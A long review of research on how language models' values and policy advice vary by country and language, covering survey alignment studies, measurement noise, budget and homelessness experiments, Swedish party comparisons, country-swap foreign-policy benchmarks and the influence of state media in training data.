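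"I am from Nigeria" is the prompt most like ordinary use. With statements of this kind, the models' answers changed by 0.15 to 0.17 but ended up at most 0.04 closer to the country's own. It isn't obvious that they should have moved at all, since the user has only mentioned a nationality and hasn't asked the model to share the views common there. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should.

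The models adjusted best to differences in religious belief and did worse on democracy and trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for example, overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. This weakness matters for policy advice because trust is often part of the dispute. Much of the Nigerian argument about petrol is over whether the government can be trusted with the savings, and an accurate picture of Nigerians' religious beliefs helps little with that question.

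In older tests, too, naming a country often helped, but not always. Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models in 2024. According to Nogueira and colleagues' summary, telling a model to answer as someone from a given place brought its answers closer to local opinion in 71 to 81 per cent of places. Models built for one region aren't necessarily better at this. Wedgwood and colleagues tried small models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

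### When the language of the question matters

Prompting in a country's language had little useful effect in these tests of general values. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that naming the country worked better than using its language, and that doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

The language of the question has a larger effect on models' answers about disputes between countries. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked models about several conflicts in the languages of both sides, and the answer reversed between languages in 36.7 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. The researchers suggest that the training text in each language contains more arguments for that side.

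*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the war in Ukraine. Three models gave more pro-Russian answers in the languages of countries where people view Russia more favourably, with a correlation of about 0.58 between the answers and Pew's polling. So the language of a question can bring an answer closer to national opinion, at least on a war that different countries' media describe very differently. That isn't always an improvement, because a Greek and a Turk who ask in their own languages who is right about the islands may get opposite answers and each become more certain, without knowing what the other was told.

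### Doubts about the measurements

Small changes in wording can also reverse an answer. Alali and colleagues put 24 political questions to nine models, with three phrasings of each. Every model changed sides on at least one question, and Mistral-7B did so on 11. The researchers also tried adding arguments, reversing the question and translating it. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and question, none of this changed the model's position, so the answers were not random. Some of the changes may be reasonable, since a person might also reconsider after hearing a counterargument.

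Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked whether such variation is large enough to spoil comparisons between models. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

For 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, the ratio was above 1, meaning that the model's answers varied more with chance and wording than the models differed from each other. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the researchers' map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. Most of the 12 models were small, but GPT-4o also had a ratio above 1 on six of ten questions.

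Technical settings also affect how close a model's opinions appear to a country's. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) had a Mistral model reason before it answered, and compared its average answers with Americans'. When the model's replies varied from run to run, as they do in normal use, it was about as close to Americans as the publics of Western countries are to one another. When Libovický made it always produce the most likely next word, it was further from Americans than Iranians are. A researcher who reported only one setting could conclude that the model was close to American opinion or far from it, depending on the setting.

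*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) criticised these tests more broadly. In Nogueira and colleagues' summary of the critique, results vary with question format, a match on one set of values doesn't predict a match on another, and models respond erratically when told to take a culture's perspective.

### From a survey answer to advice

Even a perfectly stable survey answer might be a poor guide to the advice a model would give. Surveys make a model choose from a short list, whereas an assistant can explain, set out several positions or ask what the user wants. The survey format can also change how the model interprets the question. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked GPT-4 how important leisure was in its life, it sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", on the grounds that an AI doesn't need leisure. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models tend to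 assume a multiple-choice question comes from a researcher.

Refusals remove some of the most relevant questions. Wightman and colleagues began with 47 survey questions and dropped eight because at least one model never answered them. Most of the eight were about controversial topics or particular institutions.

The task a model is given can change its preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose repeatedly between pairs of countries, such as which had the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The models did this while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, including a separate set about the value of different outcomes, the task affected the models' choices much more than paraphrasing did.

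Trhlik and colleagues tested which countries models prefer across different tasks. On matters of taste, the difference between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries moved by about two places out of 15 from one task to another. All five models favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer countries more when they had no task. A survey question with no context therefore doesn't reveal a neutral underlying preference. Preferences among countries are different from whose opinions models share, but the result is a reason to expect that models could also express different views in a ministry memo than on a survey form.

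General values are even further removed from policy, since two people can both care about the poor and disagree about whether to subsidise petrol. In the European study, a respondent's country explained much less about their agreement with most of the models when the researchers used only questions about abstract personal values. A model could express values common in a country and still give advice that few people there would support, so researchers also need to test policy recommendations directly.

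### Why researchers still use surveys

Defenders of these surveys can accept most of the criticism and still find them useful for broad comparisons. *LLMs and Cultural Values* calls treating a country as a single culture a gross simplification, but argues that a broad view has merits. Surveys cover dozens of countries at low cost, and people in those countries answer for themselves, so a researcher in California doesn't have to guess what Nigerians think.

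Different research teams have also found the default lean towards rich Western countries using different models, surveys and scoring methods. Even Nguyen and Ahmad, who are among the method's sharper critics, found it. Every model they could place on their map fell in the half that emphasises tolerance and participation. Random error could easily misplace one model, but it wouldn't push so many in the same direction. A bias shared by all the surveys could, so it's useful that Wightman and colleagues found the lean with a different survey.

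*The Culture Within* (2026) tested whether, across 43 countries, those that models represent similarly internally also give similar answers to the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance. Some models' internal representations of countries therefore reflect more than geography.

Better methods can remove some of the noise. Daryani and colleagues asked each question ten times and had the models estimate the whole spread of answers, and they cite work in which such estimates correlated above 0.96 between different wordings. Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, collecting dozens of answers and using several measures of similarity. These steps don't deal with memorisation. The World Values Survey is old and widely published, so a model may match it because the results were in its training data. The match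 would then be weak evidence of how well the model understands a country on questions nobody has polled.

The surveys are reliable enough to show the general lean of models' default opinions, and that models can describe opinion in many countries fairly well when told the country. They can't reliably show small differences between models, such as whether one is slightly closer to Swedish opinion than another.

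### Averages, disagreements and whether a policy works

A model can match a country's average opinion with an answer that few people there would choose. Suppose that on a five-point question 40 per cent of people choose 1, 20 per cent choose 3 and 40 per cent choose 5. By the European study's formula, a model gets the highest score, 0.68, by answering 3, and scores 0.60 by answering 1 or 5. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement in that study, at 0.75, and was one of two models that tended to choose the middle of the scale.

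Training a model to match a country's answers can make its own answers even less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on World Values Survey responses from up to 14 countries, then had them answer as various people from those countries. The models' agreement with the real respondents rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But on a measure of how much people from different countries differ, the trained models scored less than 11, compared with 17.5 to 31.2 for the original models and 37.9 for real respondents. Real people chose an average of 3.6 different answers to a question, while the trained models gave little more than one.

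A model can also reproduce the range of answers to each question but miss which answers tend to go together. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are often more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how much such links between answers differ from one population to another, and found distances of 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. The Mistral model that came so close to the American averages was 1.62 away from Americans on this measure. Its answers to each question were split in roughly the right proportions, but its answers to different questions weren't linked in the way Americans' answers are.

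Advising on Nigeria's petrol subsidy requires knowing that most Nigerians want it back, who disagrees, what each side fears, and who would change their minds if they trusted the government with the money. Training a model to give the majority's answer would lose all but the first of these.

Neither kind of match is evidence that a policy would work. In Sapienza and Zingales's survey, most of the American public thought that "Buy American" rules raise manufacturing employment, and few of the economists did. A model that reproduced American opinion perfectly would usually give the public's answer, and its survey score would be the same whether or not the rules raised employment.

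## Whether models fit their policy advice to the country

A model can describe Nigerian opinion accurately and still give Nigeria advice that would suit Norway. If both governments wanted to replace a fuel subsidy with cash payments, Norway could start quickly because it has a complete population register. The same timetable would probably fail in Nigeria because there are doubts about its household records.

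Researchers use locale-conditioned evaluations to look for mistakes in how models fit their answers to a country. They ask a model the same question, vary the country or language, and compare the answers. Few of these evaluations test policy advice, and the results are hard to grade because giving two countries different advice can reflect either care or prejudice.

### When advice should differ

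Variation in advice is warranted if it follows from something about the country that matters for the policy, such as its institutions, income, laws or public priorities, rather than from the country's name or reputation alone. For example, a model may have good reason to tell Nigeria to test its payment lists before it ends a subsidy. It would be unwarranted for the model to assume that Nigerian officials would steal the money while trusting a ministry elsewhere with the same audit record.

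Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish two meanings of bias. Under the first, a model is biased if its picture of a country departs from reality, so the right answer can differ from country to country. Under the second, a model is biased if it departs from an ideal of equal treatment, so the right answer is the same for every country. Research on race and gender mostly uses the second meaning. Choi, Choi and Jang prefer the first for countries because states do behave differently.

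*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) makes a related argument about social groups. It criticises fairness research for fixating on identical treatment, but also warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), identical treatment can also cause serious factual errors.

Neither meaning of bias is enough for policy advice. An accurate picture of a country doesn't settle what that country should do, and treating countries alike makes sense for a policy's general effects but not for local costs, laws or priorities. If an assistant gives two countries different recommendations, it should be able to say which local difference explains them.

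### Agreement with local experts

One way to judge advice is to compare it with what local specialists would recommend, as *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did for homelessness. The team, from the United Nations University and IBM, prepared 40 scenarios for each of four cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana) and 10 "universal" scenarios that named no city. Each scenario described a dilemma for a charity and offered four policies. Six models chose their preferred policy and ranked all four.

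Two experts from each city except Macau, which had none, did the same for 10 of their city's scenarios. The researchers compared the experts' choices most closely with those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The table shows how often first choices matched. A random choice would match an expert's first choice 25 per cent of the time.

| City | GPT-4.1 with the experts, average | The two experts with each other | Highest possible average |
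|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 75% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. No single choice can match both experts when they disagree, so if they agree on a share r of the scenarios, the best possible average is r + (1 − r)/2. GPT-4.1 came closest to this limit in the American city. With only 10 scenarios per city, though, the order could change if a few answers had been different.

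There was a similar hint in the ten universal scenarios, where GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert on six, the Barcelona expert on four and the Johannesburg expert on two. Le Coz and colleagues hypothesize that American writing on homelessness dominates the training text, but the experts could simply have had different policy philosophies.

When the researchers told four other models to consider the local context, the models agreed more often with Johannesburg's main expert, even on scenarios that already described Johannesburg. A user who supplies local facts may therefore still need to ask the model to use them.

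GPT-4.1 also tended to choose policies that protected people from immediate physical danger, while the experts more often chose training, peer support or a say in decisions. In a South Bend scenario about people living in their vehicles, GPT-4.1 picked a monitored car park and the expert picked grants to help them move into stable rooms. This disagreement is partly about goals, and on goals the expert, a scholar who works with charities, can't speak for the whole city or for the people living in their vehicles.

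The researchers also tested policies in a computer simulation of Barcelona, using three scenarios on which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed. The simulation followed 80 artificial people for two simulated months and tracked how well homeless people's needs for physical wellbeing, safety, belonging and self-esteem were met. GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better overall than the expert's. In one scenario, the score for belonging rose by 0.021 under GPT-4.1's policy and fell by 0.036 under the expert's.

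That is weak evidence that the model gave better advice. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, determined how each policy would change people's behaviour, so the result depends on its assumptions about Barcelona. Two months is also probably too short for the benefits of training or a move into housing to show. The scenarios have a similar weakness, because GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all of them, in English, from one human-written example. Experts reviewed them, but a local problem missing from GPT-4.1's training text was unlikely to appear.

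### Missing local facts

The quality of advice about a country's hospitals depends on how well the adviser knows them. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested such knowledge in 15 countries, using the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025. They asked the chatbots, in English and in local languages, to briefly describe 30 topics, including Romania's healthcare system, French secularism and immigration to Britain.

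In the study, local or subject specialists wrote or checked a one-paragraph baseline on each topic. A second group of experts, who had not drafted the baselines, used them for orientation and scored the chatbots from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. This stopped the specialists from grading chatbots against their own writing. The baseline still influenced what the graders noticed, so a chatbot was less likely to lose marks for omitting a point that the baseline also omitted.

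The chatbots generally sounded neutral and got the institutions right. Average scores across the four measures were above 4.1 for Britain, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt, and about 3.9 or lower for Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico. Balance was weakest for Peru, at 3.38, and for France and India, both at 3.50. The researchers think chatbots do best where international sources are plentiful, which would explain why the answers on Egypt, a much poorer country than France, scored well for accuracy.

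The chatbots' answers on Romanian healthcare covered low spending, staff shortages and informal payments, but largely omitted hospital fires, infection scandals and patients who had to buy their own supplies. Advice based only on the problems they covered might include more money and more doctors but leave out fire safety and infection control.

The country scores are less comparable than they look. Britain's topics were immigration and the National Health Service, while both of Argentina's concerned the military dictatorship and its legacy, and the chatbots did worse on contested history in every country. Graders may also have been stricter in some countries than in others. The omissions are therefore better evidence than a difference of a few tenths of a point between countries.

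In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the most likely official justification of each. A judge model rated how close the answers were overall to the real memoranda. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two GPT-5 models scored about 4.6 out of 5, and three Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.

The models did well on routine laws, such as those that put European Union directives into Romanian law. For proposals that arose from particular political circumstances in Romania, they gave plausible reasons with no basis in the record. Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of the context is a bigger risk to legislators than a steady ideological lean. Fifteen laws is a small sample, and explaining a government's reasons is easier than advising it. But a confident explanation that cites a nonexistent article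 of law, a kind of error the researchers found in Claude Haiku's answers, could badly mislead a legislator.

### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

Asking a model for a budget makes it put numbers on its priorities. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each divide a national social budget among 12 areas, six times for Spain and six times for Germany, for a total of 48 budgets. All four models were older than the leading models of the time.

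The prompt gave each country's budget size and main problems. Spain's problems included high youth unemployment, a housing crisis, an ageing population and underfunded long-term care. Germany's included ageing, the integration of more than two million refugees, the energy transition and a gap between east and west.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek each produced nearly the same budget for Spain as for Germany. Grok raised the share for migration from 3.4 per cent in Spain to 4.8 per cent in Germany. Claude changed its budget the most, lowering the share for pensions from 25.6 per cent in Spain to 19.7 per cent in Germany and raising the share for health from 22.4 per cent to 25.7 per cent.

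Claude's 5.9-point change in pensions is too large to put down to chance variation between runs. It is nearly four times its standard error, estimated from the spread of Claude's six answers for each country. It is less clear whether the change was good advice. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán call it coherent with the prompt, but the prompt described both populations as ageing, and refugees and energy costs are not obvious reasons to move money from pensions to health.

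All four models' budgets were also far from real ones. The models gave pensions about 15 per cent on average, while European countries spend 40 to 45 per cent of their social budgets on them. But the comparison exaggerates some of the gaps, because the models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the reference figures exclude. The last two columns of the table roughly correct for this by counting only the five areas that appear in both.

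| Area | Models, share of whole budget | Real, approximate | Models, five areas only | Real, five areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 15% | 42.5% | 25% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

After the correction, the models no longer seem to neglect health or families. They still give pensions about half their real share, and they give housing and employment far more than their real shares. The researchers think this is because models follow what people talk about, and people talk about the housing crisis much more than about pension contributions.

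A model that departs from a real budget could be proposing an improvement, since real budgets aren't necessarily good. But pensions are mostly promises that governments have already made to people who have retired or soon will. No Spanish government could halve them next year, and a model that proposes this without mentioning the obstacle has ignored feasibility.

The study can't show whether the models adapted by the right amount, because it used the same reference ranges for both countries. By the researchers' figures, Spain spends about 12.6 per cent of its GDP on pensions and 26 per cent on all social spending. That would put pensions at about 48 per cent of the social budget, above the reference range. A fairer test would compare the models' budget for each country with that country's accounts.

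### The middle of Swedish politics

Sweden's election on 13 September 2026 gave researchers a chance to compare models with a full set of party positions. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 proposals from popular online voting guides, which match users to parties, and added 10 of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts. Each task had one neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models received all the prompts in Swedish, and the 148,302 requests produced 146,350 usable texts.

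Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text from wholly for the proposal (+2) to wholly against it (−2). The voting guides supplied the parties' positions on the same scale, but without a zero, because a party had to agree or disagree. For the neutral prompts, the researchers then calculated the average distance between each model and each party:

distance = Σ |model's position − party's position| ÷ 97

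The table gives the results for three models and five of the eight parties, from left to right in Swedish politics.

| Party | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. But no model was significantly closer to one party than to another once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often land "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape".

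Grok was the exception on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03. This put it on the same side as the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats. Across all the issues, Grok was as close to the Moderates as to the Social Democrats.

A model can land in this middle without expressing moderate views. If it always wrote balanced text, its position would be 0 on every issue, and its distance from a party would be 1 plus the share of issues on which the party answered "completely". The closest party would be the one that answered "completely" least often, whatever that party's views. This matters most for GPT, which mostly wrote neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues.

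A model can also look centrist on average by supporting whatever proposal it receives, whether from the left or the right. None of the six models wrote mostly against any proposal in the neutral version. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals come from opposite sides of the debate. The neutral prompts may have encouraged this, since one of the researchers' examples asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

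Even a real match with the Swedish centre would not prove that a model had adapted to Sweden, because where the centre lies depends on a country's own parties. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scale runs from 0 for fully public welfare services to 10 for fully private ones. Swedish parties range from 2 to 6, while the Democrats stand at 4 and the Republicans at 9. A model that always answered 4 would be in the exact centre in Sweden and would agree with the Democrats in the United States, without having adapted to either country.

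The evidence fits this explanation. An earlier American study with a similar design found all the models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. In the European survey comparison, Swedes agreed with the models' default answers more than any other nation. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest instead that the models have learned Swedish party positions fairly well. Both could be true. To find out, researchers could ask the models about the same proposals for Denmark, Hungary and Poland and see whether the answers follow each country's party positions. They would also need to repeat the test over time, because a country's political centre can move, as Sweden's did when the Social Democrats dropped their opposition to joining NATO in 2022.

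The researchers had not finished checking the study's classifications against human judgement, and they tested single requests, without the chat history a regular user builds up. Models also followed explicit instructions closely. When told that a proposal was a bad idea, they argued against it at least 97 per cent of the time, so their default matters less for a user who has already picked a side.

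### Changing only the country's name

Foreign policy allows a stricter test, in which researchers change only the countries in a question. The best-known example is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The researchers had specialists write 400 scenarios about an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", then filled in real countries to make 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country considers a border treaty unfair and can either accept it or send troops into the disputed area.

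The researchers tested seven models, running the commercial ones in December 2024. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern was similar when the researchers used only scenarios that applied to all five main countries. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* also lists France among the countries that received more aggressive advice.

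These results are out of date because developers have replaced all of those models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, a 2026 version by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, adds only DeepSeek V3, which was among the models more inclined to escalate. The method is still useful because it shows that a country's name can change a model's recommendation about war.

The difference in advice between countries doesn't show which recommendation was wrong. Countries have different armies, allies, neighbours and past wars, and some of these are good reasons for different advice. The bias can also be read in opposite ways, since a Chinese official might complain that the models held China back and an American might complain that they pushed the United States towards war. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare the models' answers with.

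Choi and colleagues try to draw a standard from United Nations Security Council records. In one of their five tests, a model votes as one of the five permanent members on 66 resolutions that failed, and the researchers compare its vote with that country's actual vote. Across the tests, four models tended to make China and Russia look more opposed than the standards implied, and Britain, France and the United States more supportive. The models were fairly small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini.

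Real votes are a good standard for judging whether a model knows how a country behaves, but a poor one for judging advice, because the country may have voted unwisely. Another of the tests shows that an unbiased answer is hard to define even for questions about behaviour. The researchers told models that a resolution had been vetoed, when it had in fact passed, and asked which country had probably cast the veto. The models mostly named Russia. Choi and colleagues count this as bias, but it was a reasonable guess, because Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member if the Soviet Union's are included.

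### The same policy with a different backer

In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), Chupilkin described two policies, a shared digital platform for customs paperwork and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, and changed only which foreign power supported each one. Four models rated each policy from 0 to 100, ten times for each supporter. The table shows the average across both policies. The last column shows DeepSeek's scores when it also had to give a short justification.

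| Supporter | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, with a justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.5 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 74.8 |
| European Union | 78.6 | 72.0 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 74.5 |
| China | 66.6 | 54.5 | 49.9 | 84.8 | 61.5 |
| Russia | 63.2 | 56.9 | 36.2 | 81.0 | 47.8 |

Three of the models scored a policy much lower when China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, hardly distinguished between supporters until it was asked to explain its scores. Its score for Russian-backed policies then fell by 33 points. The same request raised Gemini's scores by 19 points for Chinese-backed policies and 16 points for Russian-backed ones. Asking a model for its reasons can therefore change its advice.

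Some of this caution could be sensible, because a government that reports its weaknesses to a system supported by Russia might be helping Russian hackers. Claude's scores broadly fit that explanation. Compared with American support, it took 8 points off the customs platform for Chinese support and 1 for Russian support, and it was much harsher on the security policy. Gemini took 27.5 points off the customs platform for Chinese support and 48.5 for Russian support, which is harder to defend because the policy leaves national tariff rules unchanged.

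Chupilkin accepts that trust between countries can affect whether a policy works, but objects that the models bring it in without being asked and without showing how much it counts. Estonia and Serbia have very different relations with Russia, so a Russian endorsement should probably affect advice to them differently. The experiment couldn't check this because the prompt didn't name a country to advise. It also used only two policies.

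*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' positions on United Nations resolutions with those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. In the modern period, GPT-5 and Claude were further from the United States than from any of the other four, and DeepSeek was closest to France. This suggests that the models do not simply follow American foreign policy. One possible reason is that they favour the humanitarian and cooperative language of the resolutions, whatever individual governments want.

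### What each test can detect

A study designed to detect advice that ignores the country usually can't detect advice that stereotypes it, so no test here covers both failures well.

| Test | Advice that ignores the country | Advice that changes without good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Le Coz and colleagues: homelessness | Partly, through disagreement with local experts | No |
| Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán: budgets | Yes, if the budgets hardly change | No, because the facts and the name change together |
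| Bruinsma and colleagues: Sweden | No, because it covers one country | No |
| Dragomir and colleagues: 15 countries | Only through missing facts | No |
| Jensen and colleagues: use of force | No | It finds changes but can't judge them |
| Chupilkin: foreign backers | No | Yes, unless trust in the backer is relevant |

A better test would vary the facts and the name separately. Researchers could describe Spain's finances, population and laws to a model twice, once with the name and once as "a European country", and do the same for Germany. If y is the share of the budget that the model gives to pensions, then

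effect of the facts = y(Spain's facts, no name) − y(Germany's facts, no name)

effect of the name = y(Spain's facts, "Spain") − y(Spain's facts, no name)

If a model adapts well, its advice should change clearly when the facts about the country change, and in a direction that specialists from both countries can defend. Changing only the name should make little difference if the description is complete. A model may identify Spain from the description alone, so the researchers would also need to include some invented countries.

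A country's name can change a model's advice for good reason, because no description includes everything. The name "Nigeria" might lead a model to give more weight to cheap petrol, since many Nigerians see it as their share of the oil wealth. That would be warranted, and the model should be able to give the reason. If the name instead made the model doubt a ministry whose audit record was as good as Norway's, local reviewers could identify this as prejudice. Researchers would need to ask for the reasons in a separate run, since Chupilkin's results show that asking for them can change the answer.

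## Countries where public debate is censored or state-led

In September 2024 China's legislature voted to raise the retirement age, which for men will rise from 60 to 63 over 15 years. Suppose a user asks whether China should raise it further. Chinese economists have openly discussed the pension system's finances for years, and many people complained online in 2024 about having to work longer. But China allows no independent trade unions, so nobody could organise strikes like those French unions held in 2023 against raising France's retirement age. An assistant that looked for the domestic debate would find experts in favour, scattered complaints and no organised opposition, and could easily mistake this for consent.

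Censorship weakens the self-government argument for following the domestic debate. The assistant's picture of that debate may also come partly from text the state wrote.

### How state media reach a model

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how state-directed news in China enters the training data of language models. The Communist Party's Publicity Department writes an article and directs newspapers to print it. Other websites copy the text, automated crawlers collect the pages, and developers train models on them. Censors delete some of what critics write, so the crawlers never find it.

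The researchers gathered 530,694 of these scripted articles and another 198,872 from an app that teaches official doctrine. They searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents matched, 1.64 per cent of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the scripted text.

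Commercial developers rarely reveal their training text, so the team tested whether models had memorised phrases typical of state media. When given the first half of these 20-word phrases, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese websites. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the test on current models and found much higher rates.

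State media are a much smaller part of the English web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from two large web datasets built for training AI models. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

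This shift came more from a loss of independent pages than from a rise in propaganda. Over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of those pages, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Li and colleagues think the sharp change after 2024 happened because publishers, mainly independent ones, opted out of web crawlers, while most controlled outlets did not.

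In some smaller languages, state media supply far more of the text: 17.8 per cent of pages in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian. The figure for Hausa is 7 per cent, but nearly all of that comes from independent broadcasters, presumably foreign ones with Hausa services, such as the BBC.

Web search doesn't solve the problem, because a model may find the same outlets online. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media to consult about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers.

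### More favourable answers in the country's own language

Waight and colleagues tested whether state media change a model's answers by giving extra training on Chinese documents to Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had smaller effects. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models, because the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most.

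The team then put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. They translated GPT-3.5's answers into the same language, and nine research assistants compared them in pairs without knowing which prompt each answered. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. With another model as the judge, the figures for China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

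These percentages count how often one answer was more favourable, and the difference could be slight. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said in English that it is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. The comparison also doesn't show that the English answer is accurate, since English text has its own slants.

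The final study covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway, each home to at least 70 per cent of its main language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. Messing's update covers 38 countries and reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this tendency. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account in Good Authority, says they have no evidence that governments intended the effect.

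Sincere opinion could also explain this strong correlation, since people in some countries with little press freedom may think well of their governments and write accordingly. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, which rules out a general tendency to be polite in some languages. It doesn't rule out sincere local opinion, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of censorship. The Chinese evidence is stronger because the researchers could trace the state's wording into training text and observe its effect on a model.

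### The language of the prompt and the developer's country

A Chinese model might favour China because of its developer or because people use it in Chinese. To separate these effects, Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested two American and two Chinese models in English and Chinese. They combined 30 issues from American news about China and 30 from Chinese news about the United States with 100 writing tasks, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. With three framings and two languages, each model received 36,000 prompts. The table shows how often the models wrote wholly favourable or wholly critical texts on the China-related issues.

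| Model | Favourable, English | Favourable, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 20.2% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

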